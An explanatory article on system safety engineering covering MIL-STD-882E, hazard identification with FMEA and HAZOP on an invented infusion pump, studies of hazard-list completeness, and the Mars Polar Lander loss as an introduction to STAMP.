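# System safety: finding, rating, eliminating and controlling hazards over a system's life, and its use for general-purpose AI

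## What system safety means and how the work is organised

System safety is a branch of engineering and management whose practitioners look for ways a system could harm people, property or the environment. They eliminate the hazards they can, control the rest, and monitor the system until it is retired. The discipline grew out of the US missile programmes of the 1950s and 1960s, and engineers in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and transport now use versions of it. In 2025 the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by some thirty governments, recommended the approach for general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task in many contexts.

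A system safety engineer starts work before there is any accident to learn from and studies the whole system, including its software and the people who run it.

### The definition in MIL-STD-882E

The usual starting point is the US Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. It defines system safety as applying "engineering and management principles, criteria, and techniques" to "achieve acceptable risk". The work must stay within "the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost" and continue "throughout all phases of the system life-cycle".

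Engineering and management are separate jobs in system safety. Engineers find hazards and design them out, or reduce the risk where they cannot. Managers plan and staff that work, track every hazard, and make sure that someone with authority signs to accept any remaining risk. An engineer who finds a hazard in a nearly finished design cannot design it out unless a manager will pay for the redesign. *MIL-STD-882A* (1977), an early edition of the Department of Defense's standard, states in its foreword that the safety of a system "depends directly on management emphasis", and *MIL-STD-882C* (1993) retains the sentence.

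The 2012 glossary describes safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. No aircraft that flies is free from such conditions, so the Department of Defense aims for the more modest, attainable goal of "acceptable risk". A risk is acceptable if the appropriate authority "is willing to accept [it] without additional mitigation". Because the definition contains no number, two programmes with the same hazard could in good faith reach different answers, but somebody in each programme has to decide.

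One of the constraints, "operational effectiveness and suitability", is a procurement term for whether a system does its job and whether people can keep it running in the field. The Department therefore does not count keeping a fighter aircraft in its hangar as a solution, even though it would endanger very few people there. Every project also trades safety against cost and time, and a manager who has to write those trades down and sign them will make them more carefully. That is probably the best reply to the concern that putting cost and time into a definition of safety can look like permission to trade lives for schedule.

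"All phases" covers research, design, testing, production, use and disposal. Disposal can also be hazardous, for example when the crew dismantling an old missile has to deal with its propellant. The Department counts personnel, data, facilities and services as parts of the "system", along with equipment, so an operator who misreads a display is part of the system being studied.

### The basic vocabulary

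In a home with a two-year-old, a pot of water is boiling on a front burner with its handle sticking out over the edge of the stove.

A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a pot of scalding water within a child's reach, even if no one is ever hurt. An *accident* is an unplanned event that causes harm, such as the child pulling the pot down. US military standards call this a mishap and define it to cover only unintentional harm, which matters because weapons are meant to cause harm. A *causal factor* is anything that brings the hazard about, and it need not be a broken part. In this example, the cook turned the handle outwards, the manufacturer put the burners at the front edge, and a ringing phone distracted the cook.

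*Risk* combines the severity of a possible harm with its probability. In the kitchen example, the harm is a burn that needs hospital treatment, and the probability is the chance of one in a year of cooking. A *control* is any measure that lowers the severity or the probability, such as using the back burner or fitting a rail along the front of the stove. The Department's term is "mitigation measure", which includes removing the hazard altogether. *Residual risk* is the risk left once the controls are in place. For example, even if the cook uses the back burner, the child could still be burned when the cook carries the pot past them to the sink.

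The 2012 glossary has no entry for residual risk, though the term is common in the field. It does define initial risk, the first assessment of a hazard, which engineers keep as a fixed baseline, and target risk, the level a manager plans to reach. Comparing residual risk with initial risk shows how much the controls achieved, and comparing it with target risk shows whether the plan worked.

People new to the subject tend to confuse hazards with causal factors. The distinction matters in practice because removing a hazard also protects against causes that nobody has thought of. A parent can do this by keeping boiling water out of reach, whereas always turning the handle inwards fixes only one cause and leaves all the others.

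### Safety and reliability

Engineers measure reliability as the probability that a part or system does what its specification requires, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Safety concerns harm, and a system can have either property without the other. A stove burner that lights at every turn of the knob is reliable, but it is unsafe if it boils water within a child's reach. A burner with an oversensitive gas cut-off that goes out while dinner is cooking is unreliable, but this failure delays the meal without burning anyone.

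Raising reliability can even lower safety. Suppose a valve controls the flow of a drug to a patient, and it sticks shut on 1% of uses and sticks open on another 1% (the numbers are invented). An engineer who wants more reliable delivery adds a second valve beside the first, so that the drug flows if either one opens. If the valves fail independently, delivery now fails only when both stick shut, which happens on 0.01 × 0.01 of uses, or one in 10,000. But the drug also flows when it should not if either valve sticks open, and the chance of that has nearly doubled, to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. Placing one valve behind the other instead reduces the chance of unwanted flow to one in 10,000 but raises the chance of failed delivery to 1.99%. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether too much or too little of the drug does more harm, which the reliability figures don't measure.

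Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued for decades that reliability and safety are different. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) lists a "confusion of reliability and safety" among the limitations of two well-known schools of accident research. One school holds that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems; the other studies organisations, such as the crews of aircraft carriers, that run dangerous technology with few accidents. Leveson's *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* describes accidents that better parts do not prevent, because they come from interactions among components and can happen even when no component fails.

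Reliability still matters wherever people depend on a system to keep working. Operators can shut down a nuclear reactor when in doubt, but a pilot at 10,000 metres cannot do the same with an aircraft's engines, so engine failure is itself a hazard.

### From fly-fix-fly to MIL-STD-882

For a long time engineers learned about safety mostly from accidents. O'Reilly's *The History of System Safety* describes the aviation version of this approach, known as fly-fix-fly. Designers built an aircraft with the best knowledge they had, pilots flew it until a problem appeared or it crashed, and the designers corrected the fault and sent it up again. This suited low, slow aircraft. It is still very useful in commercial aviation, where basic designs change so slowly that the lesson of one crash applies to aircraft built years later. It was no use for nuclear weapons or space flight, which had to be safe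 the first time.

When the Atlas and Titan intercontinental missiles were being developed in the 1950s, nobody was assigned responsibility for system safety. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), each designer, manager and engineer was responsible for the reliability of a single component or subsystem, and many problems at the interfaces went unnoticed. Within eighteen months of the Atlas F fleet becoming operational, four of its 71 missiles blew up in their silos during testing. The Air Force had typically blamed most accidents on pilot error, but that could not explain these explosions because the missiles had no pilots.

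The Air Force responded with written requirements, first for its ballistic missile contractors in 1962 and then, in 1963, in a broader specification called MIL-S-38130. *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (Smith, 2008) summarises the history of the Department of Defense standard that followed. The first version, issued in July 1969, made a system safety programme mandatory for everything the Department bought. The 1977 revision made risk acceptance central and added probability to the existing categories of severity. The 1984 revision was the first to cover software in some detail, and the 1993 revision removed the separate software tasks and had contractors analyse hardware and software together. The 2000 revision, a product of procurement reform, stated what the Department wanted and let contractors decide how to achieve it, so it dropped the detailed task descriptions. Government and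 industry soon asked for them back because they wanted something to cite in contracts, and MIL-STD-882E restored them in May 2012.

That edition, amended by Change 1, is still in force in late 2026. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) marks Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, as the most current version. The document history on GlobalSpec's page for an older edition, *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1996), showed nothing newer on 1 September 2026. In May, the Department of the Air Force (2026) was still citing 882E in its own safety rules. The amendments are small. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists a definition of civilian harm, a mention of civilian-harm requirements among those a programme should identify, and minor wording edits. It lists no change to the definition of system safety or to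 the process.

Revision F has not appeared, and for a while it was unclear whether the standard would survive. US policy tells federal agencies to prefer industry standards where they can, so a Pentagon working group looked for a replacement. According to Hales, it identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation. The group rejected that one in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require anyone to approve a risk before exposing people to it. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported 62 gaps in the current standard as of October 2024. The Air Force would write revision F in stages, with a G to follow, but only if the working group recommended it and a standards council approved. In *System Safety Engineering*, its web page on the discipline, the Department of Defense says it is "imperative to further develop and optimize" system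 safety as autonomous systems and AI features spread.

### The eight steps

The Department of Defense divides the work into eight "elements". The table lists them in order, with the phases in which most of the effort falls. The right-hand column is an inference, because the Department ties its optional tasks to phases but not the elements.

| Step | What people do | Main phases |
| --- | --- | --- |
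| 1. Document the approach | Plan how to manage hazards, list the requirements that apply, open a hazard log | Concept, with updates later |
| 2. Identify hazards | Search the hardware, software, interfaces, users and surroundings, with help from past accident records | First list at concept, detailed analysis in design, again for each design change |
| 3. Assess risk | Rate the severity and probability of each possible accident | As soon as a hazard enters the log, then again as the design firms up |
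| 4. Identify controls | List the options and estimate how far each would reduce the risk | Concept and early design |
| 5. Reduce risk | Choose controls and build them in | Design and development |
| 6. Verify and validate | Check that each control is present and that it works | Development and production |
| 7. Accept risk | Obtain a decision from the proper authority | Before people are first exposed, tests included |
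| 8. Manage life-cycle risk | Watch for accidents, complaints and changes, and reopen the log | Use, until disposal |

For every hazard, the log records the possible accidents, the risk ratings, the controls that engineers considered and chose, the evidence that those controls work, and the acceptance decision. The Department asks for a "closed-loop" system, which in practice means that each hazard stays open until it has a recorded outcome.

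The order of the steps is a guide, and the Department expects people to return to earlier steps when, for example, a test in step 6 reveals a hazard that nobody listed in step 2. The matrix of optional tasks shows how the work changes from phase to phase. A preliminary hazard list belongs to the earliest phase, when buyers are still choosing what kind of system they want. Subsystem analysis does not apply in that phase because no subsystems exist yet. It is done mostly in the next two phases, and after production starts it is generally repeated only when someone changes the design.

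System safety work is deliberately weighted towards the early stages. The Department of Defense's 1977 edition calls a formal programme that stresses early hazard identification the "principal contribution" of system safety. One reason is that early changes cost less. Moving a stove's knobs from the front to the back takes a few minutes on a sketch. Once the factory has made its tooling, the same change requires new tooling and repeated tests. Once 100,000 stoves are in kitchens, it requires a recall, and some owners never respond to recall letters.

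Late changes also tend to be less effective, because once a product is on sale, a warning label is often the only remedy anyone can afford. The Department ranks designing a hazard out as the most effective remedy, and signs, procedures and training as the least effective.

In practice, however, engineers often do safety work in reaction to accidents after deployment, as Fairley, Pyster and Squires concede in *System Safety*, an article in a systems engineering reference work. They also describe a matching list of eight activities from an Air Force instruction as "quite generic and applicable to almost any system safety process", so a process written for weapons can also be used for hospital equipment.

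### The worked example: an infusion pump

A hospital infusion pump will carry the later steps. The pump is invented and its numbers are illustrative. (A real manufacturer would work under medical-device standards such as ISO 14971, whose steps are similar.)

The bedside pump pushes an opioid painkiller from a bag, through a tube, into the patient's vein. Too little of the drug leaves the patient in pain, but the main hazard is that the pump delivers it faster than the patient can tolerate, which slows breathing and can stop it.

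A motor squeezes the tube to move the liquid, and a clamp closes the tube when someone opens the pump door. One sensor detects air in the tube and another detects a blockage. There is a keypad, a screen, an alarm speaker and a battery for when the mains supply fails. Software runs the motor, at a rate it works out from two numbers:

$$\text{flow rate (mL/h)} = \frac{\text{prescribed dose (mg/h)}}{\text{concentration (mg/mL)}}$$

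To deliver 2 mg of opioid an hour from a bag containing 1 mg per mL, the pump runs at 2 mL an hour. The bag holds 100 mL, so a patient who received all of it at once would get fifty hours' worth. The software also checks each dose against a drug library, a table of permitted concentrations and dose limits. It requires the nurse to confirm any dose above 4 mg an hour and blocks the pump from starting above 8 mg an hour. No sensor detects what is in the bag, so the software relies on the concentration the nurse selects.

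Several people handle the pump or something it depends on. A doctor prescribes the dose, a pharmacist prepares the bag and maintains the library, a nurse sets the pump and answers its alarms, and a technician repairs the pump and installs new software over the hospital's wireless network. The patient may be asleep, and visitors sometimes press buttons. Under the Department's definition, the system includes all the staff, the library and the label on the bag.

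At night, one nurse on the ward looks after six patients, several of them on pumps whose alarms sound alike. Porters take patients to the scanner with the pump running on its battery. The hospital group owns 1,000 of these pumps and expects to keep them for ten years. Each pump gives about 200 infusions a year, so the fleet will give about two million in that time. A fault that occurs once in a million infusions should therefore happen about twice.

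## Finding hazards that come from failed parts and departures from the design

When work on the infusion pump begins, the engineers have only a sketch of the design, a rough description of who will use the pump and where, and what they know about earlier pumps. They use these to write a first list of hazards, which they correct and extend as the design develops.

### The first list

Injury usually takes energy, so many engineers begin by listing where a system stores or carries it. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps*, trace the idea to Gibson and Haddon, who in the 1960s described accidents as unwanted releases of energy. An infusion pump's bag hangs above the patient, so gravity alone can drive the drug into the vein. The motor builds up pressure in the tube, mains current can give a shock, and the battery can overheat. The list also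 includes the drug, a chemical that can stop a person's breathing.

The Department of Defense also expects engineers to read accident reports, test records and the hazard logs of similar systems at this stage. For pumps, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists the most frequently reported problems in *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014): software error messages, mistakes in use, broken components, battery failure, alarm failure, and delivery of too much or too little fluid. Manufacturers had reported some problems as "unknown", but later analysis traced many of these to design faults that the manufacturers could have corrected before sale.

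Gao and colleagues studied 70 infusion pump recalls from 2001 to 2017, all in the FDA's most serious class. Inaccurate dosing was an important source of risk, and component failure was the main direct cause. Because recalls concern defective products, an analyst who relied on them would learn less about the mistakes that tired nurses make with pumps that work properly.

Checklists help fill gaps in a team's experience. In 2010, for example, Zhang and colleagues grouped the hazards of insulin pumps under five headings: therapeutic, energetic, chemical or biological, mechanical, and environmental. The environmental heading might prompt someone to ask whether patients will wear the pump into an MRI room, where the scanner's magnet can stop the pump's motor or pull the pump across the room.

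The engineers then go through everything the pump connects to. The FDA counts the tubing, the hospital network, the patient, the user and the surroundings as parts of an infusion pump system, and hazards can arise wherever two of these interact. The network might drop out halfway through a drug library update. People other than the patient are also exposed, including the technician who opens the case with the mains power on and the cleaner who mops up after a leaking bag.

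After a day or two the list might have a dozen entries, such as too much opioid, too little opioid, air in the vein, electric shock, infection, and opioid reaching someone other than the patient.

### How the list grows

For this preliminary hazard list, the Department of Defense asks for only a brief description of each hazard and its causal factors. In the preliminary hazard analysis that follows, engineers search more widely for hazards and add a first risk rating and some possible controls. For software, they consider commands that it might send by mistake, fail to send, send at the wrong time or send with the wrong magnitude. The pump's motor, for example, might start when it should not, fail to stop, stop late or run too fast.

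A requirements analysis turns the hazards into design requirements. For example, the hazard "too much opioid" leads to a requirement that no drug may flow while the pump door is open. The analysis also specifies how to check that the finished pump meets this requirement.

Once the pump has distinct subsystems, engineers examine each one in a subsystem hazard analysis. They check that the door assembly meets the requirement, and they look for hazards that its design has introduced, such as a clamp that jams half closed. The analysis of the display also covers the possibility that a nurse misreads it.

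The system hazard analysis covers how subsystems affect one another. Engineers should use it to catch common-cause failures, in which one event defeats several parts or controls they had assumed were independent. For example, a spilled cup of tea could short-circuit both the blockage sensor and the alarm speaker, which may look like separate protections on a diagram.

An operating and support hazard analysis typically starts later, when there are procedures to study. Engineers follow the nurse who changes a bag in the dark, the porter who unplugs the pump and the technician who loads new software. They record how often people do each hazardous job and how many people take part. Much of what they learn goes into warnings, manuals and training courses, but they may also find that the design has to change.

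The Department does not prescribe one method for all this work. Two of the best known are failure modes and effects analysis and the hazard and operability study. Engineers using the first might start with a way a pump can fail and trace the effects, while those using the second might start with a departure from the intended flow and trace it back to the pump.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

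Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is common in the aerospace and car industries, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s, according to *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012). A team divides the system into parts, down to the lowest level it wants to consider, and lists the ways each part can fail (its failure modes). It then traces the effects of each failure upwards, first on neighbouring parts, then on the whole system and finally on people. FMEA has versions for product designs, processes, functions and software, according to *Risk-Based Fault Detection Using Bayesian Networks*.

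The pump's door clamp is a good part to start with, because it alone holds back the drug once a nurse opens the door and the motor releases the tube. The clamp could fail to close, close only partly, close while the pump is running, or fail to reopen.

The team traces the effects of each of these failure modes. If the clamp fails to close, the tube stays open and gravity starts to empty a bag holding fifty hours' worth of opioid into the patient. If it closes while the pump is running, it blocks the tube, the alarm sounds, and the patient is in pain until someone comes. For each failure mode the team also writes down possible causes (a worn spring, dried drug in the hinge, a careless repair) and how anyone would notice. No sensor monitors the clamp, so nobody would know it had stuck until it was needed. The team then recommends changes.

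Working part by part makes it hard to overlook a component, but teams usually consider one failure at a time. A broken alarm speaker hurts nobody by itself, and if a tube is blocked, a working alarm soon brings a nurse. The two failures together can leave a patient in pain all night. A team that writes "no effect" in the speaker's row will miss this. Fault trees are better suited to such pairs because engineers build them downwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it.

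An existing control can also lead an analyst to stop work on a row too early. At a human factors forum, Brinsdon Farr presented an FMEA of programming an intravenous pump. The row for an incorrect dose has the maximum severity score of 10, but it recommends no action. It lists a drug library that rejects doses outside a set range as the existing control. Such a library doesn't catch a wrong dose inside the range. If the decimal key on the invented pump wears out, a nurse who tries to enter 0.4 mg an hour enters 4 mg an hour instead, ten times the prescription. The pump doesn't ask for confirmation because it does so only above 4 mg an hour.

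### Hazard and operability studies

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team starts from what the system should do and asks how its behaviour could depart from that. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, calls it probably the most widely used technique for identifying hazards in the process industry, where teams go through a chemical plant one line at a time. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) divides the procedure into four steps:

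1. Define the scope and form a team of people who know the design, operation and maintenance of the system.
2. Identify the system's elements and draw up a model of it.
3. Consider how each operating parameter could deviate from its intended value.
4. Identify the hazards, their causes and possible remedies.

In the third step, the team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early", "late" and "other than" to the pump's intended functions, one of which is to deliver the drug to the vein at the set rate. The leader reads out "more", and the team discusses what could make the flow too high, what would happen to the patient and which existing safeguards would help. "Reverse" is less obvious but still relevant, because a technician could take the motor out and put it back the wrong way round.

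The result depends heavily on how the team states the design intent. Teams often just pick parameters from a checklist, and the consultancy Primatech warns that this probably causes them to miss scenarios. If the pump's stated intent covers only flow, the team will have no prompt to ask what happens when the pump delivers the wrong drug at the right flow.

The table applies both methods to the pump, with three failure modes followed by three deviations.

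| Method | Starting point | What happens | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FMEA | Door clamp sticks open | The nurse opens the door, and gravity empties the bag into the vein | Overdose |
| FMEA | Decimal key stops working | The nurse enters 0.4 mg/h, and the pump delivers 4 mg/h | Overdose |
| FMEA | Alarm speaker goes silent | A blockage stops the drug, and no one hears an alarm | Untreated pain |
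| HAZOP | "More" drug | The bag holds 5 mg/mL, but the nurse selects 1 mg/mL, so a 2 mg/h prescription becomes 10 mg/h | Overdose |
| HAZOP | "Late" blockage alarm | At 2 mL/h pressure builds slowly, and the drug stored in the stretched tube rushes in when the nurse clears the blockage | Pain, then a sudden extra dose |
| HAZOP | "Reverse" flow | A technician refits the motor with its wires swapped, and the pump draws blood up the tube | Blood loss and no pain relief |

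Nothing has broken in the fourth row, so an FMEA team would find that hazard only if it treated the nurse's choice of concentration as something that can fail, which only some teams do.

### Writing a usable entry

The hazard entry "overdose" is too vague for an engineer to act on. A usable entry includes the source of the harm, the mechanism that releases it and the outcome. An entry for the clamp might read: "An opioid bag hangs above the patient. The door clamp sticks open when a nurse opens the door to change the tube. The bag empties into the vein within minutes, and the patient stops breathing."

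Engineers can intervene at each part of the entry. They could put less drug in the bag, redesign the clamp or monitor the patient's breathing. PDHengineer, a provider of engineering courses, adds the source's location to the entry, because designers can sometimes prevent an accident by moving the source away from whatever would trigger it. A bag hung level with the patient would drain much more slowly.

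The entry then goes into the hazard log. As well as the risk ratings, controls and acceptance decision, the Department of Defense wants the log to show which hardware and software versions the hazard applies to, what the system is doing at the time, and who has to act. The clamp's entry might begin like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | H-07: open path from a raised opioid bag to the vein |
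| Causal factors | Clamp stuck open by a worn spring, dried drug or a faulty repair |
| Possible accident | Fatal overdose |
| Applies to | Pump hardware version 1, all software versions |
| System mode | Bag or tube change, door open |
| Initial risk | Awaiting assessment |
| Possible controls | Tube that seals itself when it leaves the pump; sensor on the clamp |
| Person responsible | Lead engineer, door assembly |
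| Status | Open; entered after the FMEA of the door assembly |

The worn spring is only one of the causal factors, so fitting a stronger spring would not be enough to close the entry.

The UK Ministry of Defence tells its project teams to start a hazard log once they have defined the system's boundaries and begun to identify hazards. They must keep every entry for the life of the system, and mark it closed if the hazard no longer applies, so that an engineer who brings back an old design years later can find out why a predecessor dropped it.

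### How complete and repeatable are the results?

If these methods found every hazard, two competent teams would produce the same list. British defence researchers had a rare chance to check this when two contractors competed for a contract for equipment on a land vehicle. In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) report how independent safety auditors compared the two hazard logs. Both contractors had experienced safety engineers and used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. They spent 344 and 350 hours on the early safety work.

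Midway through the assessment phase, one contractor had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, excluding those from some optional features that the customer later abandoned. Only 22 of the 56 different hazards were on both lists. By the end of the phase, the contractors had listed 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 of the 46 different hazards on both lists. The lists still had odd gaps, as one contractor had missed excessive vibration and the other had missed inadequate ventilation.

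The overlap also gives an estimate of how many hazards both contractors missed. Biologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to count animals: they tag one catch, release it, and see how many tagged animals turn up in the next. If the lists contain $N_1$ and $N_2$ hazards and share $N_{12}$, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{N_1 \times N_2}{N_{12}}$$

This gives 40 × 41 / 35, or about 47, for the final logs, so each contractor had found roughly 85 to 88% of the estimated total. At the midpoint the estimate was 67.5, of which the contractors had found 49% and 67%.

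The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice, some hazards are easier to find than others, and if both teams find the easy ones, the overlap grows and the estimated total comes out too low. The 85% is therefore probably too high. A different auditor did the matching the second time, so part of the improvement may come from more lenient matching.

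Hospital teams have agreed much less. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two workshops on the same day about a London service that monitors patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Each had five participants, matched by profession, and the same facilitators led both. One group spent two hours on a structured what-if technique, a form of brainstorming with prompts, and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72. Only 17 of the 61 risks fully matched one on the FMEA list, and 11 more partly matched. Of the twelve risks that the FMEA group rated most serious and wanted to pursue, none fully matched a risk found in the other workshop.

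A capture-recapture estimate put the total at about 190 risks, which would mean about 80 appeared on neither list. The estimate is uncertain because the groups were small, new to the methods and short of time. Each group also used only one method, so the study cannot separate the effects of the method from those of the people.

Both groups' omissions are more informative than the estimate. The groups worked from a diagram of tasks that the service itself controlled, and their lists largely omitted the serious problems that earlier investigations had found in its communication with other services, particularly family doctors. The FMEA group raised the question of whether patients understood their treatment, but "parked" it because it didn't fit the diagram, and it never reached the final results. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic takes blood.

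Another way to test a list is to compare it with what has gone wrong. Shebl and colleagues did this with two hospital teams that had each carried out an FMEA on the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team had listed 50 failures, and only 17 were on both lists. The researchers then took 22 relevant incidents from three years of the hospitals' reports. The teams had anticipated the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, an ordinary failure and the most common type in the reports, but neither team had listed it. Staff do not report every incident, and 22 is a small sample.

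The Finnish researchers Suokas and Pyy (1988) found a similar shortfall in industry in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*. They collected 51 incidents from seven process plants and 18 more from a data bank, then judged which contributing factors HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified in a plant-wide analysis. They put the share at 55% overall, with 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions and 33% for management and information. Because they were judging hypothetical analyses and already knew what had happened, the ranking of the three types of factor is more trustworthy than the percentages.

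HAZOP did better in earlier experiments by Suokas. Caseley and colleagues report that it found 89% of the hazards it could have been expected to find, and they give its validity against accident reports as 71%. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Suokas, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), attributes many omissions to the search procedure, which works more like a rule of thumb than an algorithm. Guide words help a team decide where to look, but the team still has to think of the causes. Thoroughness also varies when AI models do the analysis. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), models from five vendors applied another method, STPA, to hardware systems, and their thoroughness differed more than threefold.

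The evidence supports using these methods, but not relying on a single workshop. The contractors, who had trained staff, hundreds of hours and time to revise their logs, did best. Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods with incident data. The Finnish figures suggest putting the extra effort into people and management, where the analyses found the least.

### Spotting a weak list

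A reviewer can start by checking the hazard list for entries in which nothing has broken. If every entry describes a failed part, the team has probably done an FMEA and stopped there. The pump's list, for instance, should include the wrong concentration, a hazard in which the keypad, motor and software all work correctly.

A copied list may give the same three causes under every hazard, or include an entry for a part that the product doesn't have. The reviewer can also check for hazards that arise from this product's particular use. If the pump's list omits wireless updates and trips to the scanner, it could have been copied from another pump's list.

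Vague wording is another warning sign. One of the British contractors had a single entry for "human error" where its rival listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals, each of which an engineer can do something about.

The reviewer should ask what the team left out and why. Potts and colleagues suggest that teams record issues that seem out of scope and review them regularly, which would have kept patients' understanding under discussion. The UK Ministry of Defence wants the safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, to justify why the chosen techniques are enough to find the full range of credible hazards.

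The quality of the analysis also depends on who does it and how long they have. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, advise that a HAZOP leader should have no responsibility for the process under study. Feltoe holds the leader chiefly responsible for the review's quality, but warns that organisational failings can also spoil it. Lack of time is one such failing. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (2026), hospital staff proposed 19 topics for FMEA over six months and completed eight. Seven of the others were not completed because participants had no time.

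Changes to a draft list of failure modes are reassuring, because specialists who return a draft unchanged may not have read it closely. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (2021) describes a British radiotherapy centre where a facilitator drafted 34 failure modes, and the full team removed two and added four.

Reviewers who want a more formal method can use the checklist in *The quality assessment of safety analysis* (Rouhiainen, 1990) to judge how a team carried out its analysis. Rouhiainen tested it by having assessors review the same analysis independently and by comparing their findings with real incidents, and it did reveal deficiencies. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) proposed measuring how fully teams record existing safeguards, based on oil and gas facilities in Indonesia.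 This is easier to measure than the number of hazards a team missed, but a team could document every safeguard against the hazards it knows and still overlook other hazards.

The most direct check of the hazard log takes an afternoon. The reviewer picks ten incident reports from similar products, preferably ones the team has not seen, and looks for each incident in the log. If four are missing, the team has more work to do. For a costly or dangerous system, it may be worth paying a second team to analyse one subsystem without seeing the first team's list, then applying the capture-recapture formula to the two lists.

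## Finding hazards that arise when every part works

On 3 December 1999, NASA's Mars Polar Lander turned to enter the Martian atmosphere, and its antenna swung away from Earth as planned. Controllers expected a signal from the surface a little over half an hour later, but it never came. To save money, the project had decided that the lander would not send data during its descent, so investigators had no record of its last minutes.

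### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, appointed a review board. According to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board found "compelling evidence" that the descent engines had shut down too early. Without flight data, it could not rule out six other causes.

The lander was meant to come down on a parachute and then on its engines. To keep it from tipping over, the software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown. Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor, which the software read 100 times a second. It counted two positive readings in a row from any one leg as a touchdown.

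The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute. In tests, the jolt usually made the sensors give a false signal, with average durations of 5 to 33 milliseconds. Because the readings were 10 milliseconds apart, a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always produced two positive readings, and a slightly shorter one sometimes did. The software then recorded a touchdown and never cleared it.

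About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software began to act on the touchdown data. It first checked for sensors that were stuck on. The sensors passed because the false signal had ended, but the software had stored that signal as a touchdown, so it cut the engines. Casani, who had chaired the review board, put the impact speed at about 22 metres per second, compared with a planned 2.4 (*Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, 2000).

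No part had to break for this to happen. Engineers had seen the sensors give brief false signals in a leg test in June 1997. The software followed its written specification, which called for a shutdown after two consecutive positive readings from a good sensor but did not state when those readings had to occur. The requirements for the whole system said that the software was not to use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure the project later changed to 40. JPL found that the software specification omitted this limit, so software that followed the specification violated the system's requirements.

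The software started reading the sensors early to keep the load on the processor steady, because sudden changes in load had caused trouble on other missions. Engineers fixed the fault on the next lander by adding one line of code that reset the stored value.

An analyst who looks only for failures could easily miss this hazard. An FMEA of the sensor would probably include "stuck on" and "stuck off". The engineers tested the software with a sensor stuck on, and it correctly ignored that sensor, which gave them some confidence in the design. They did not test it with a working sensor that gave a brief false signal. The engineer responsible for the sensors, who probably knew about those signals, was not at the software reviews. A full leg test in 1998 might also have revealed the problem, but the sensors were wired wrongly, and nobody repeated the test after technicians corrected the wiring.

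The older methods did identify the hazard. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 JPL specialists drew up a fault tree that included a premature touchdown signal, but they stopped worrying about it after the contractor, Lockheed Martin, described how it had designed and tested the software. The fault became apparent only after the loss, when a test engineer working on the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down anyway. Spaceflight Now reported that the sensors on that lander tripped in four of five leg tests.

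### Two explanations: Perrow and STAMP

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have accidents however carefully people run them. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack or time for anyone to step in. When a system is both, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can stop them. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one also adds complexity. Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

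Mars Polar Lander was tightly coupled, since its software had 50 milliseconds to act and people on Earth were too far away to intervene. But the accidents Perrow describes begin with several small failures, and the lander's engines could shut down early without any failure.

Nancy Leveson takes a more hopeful view in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), a book about STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). An accident model is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes safety as a "dynamic control problem rather than a failure prevention problem".

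Control here means a loop. A cook turns a knob (a control action), the water heats up (the controlled process), and the cook sees it boil (feedback). The cook has a mental picture of the kitchen, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model. A cook who wrongly believes that the child is in the next room may carry a pot of boiling water into the child's path. In software, the process model is a set of stored values. On the lander, one of these values wrongly indicated a touchdown while the lander was still 40 metres up.

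In STAMP, an accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a safety constraint, such as "the engines must keep running until the lander is on the ground". This can happen because a part breaks, feedback is missing or late, a command gets lost, or two controllers give conflicting orders. Leveson and Thomas count managers, regulators and insurers as controllers too, because they influence what engineers and operators do.

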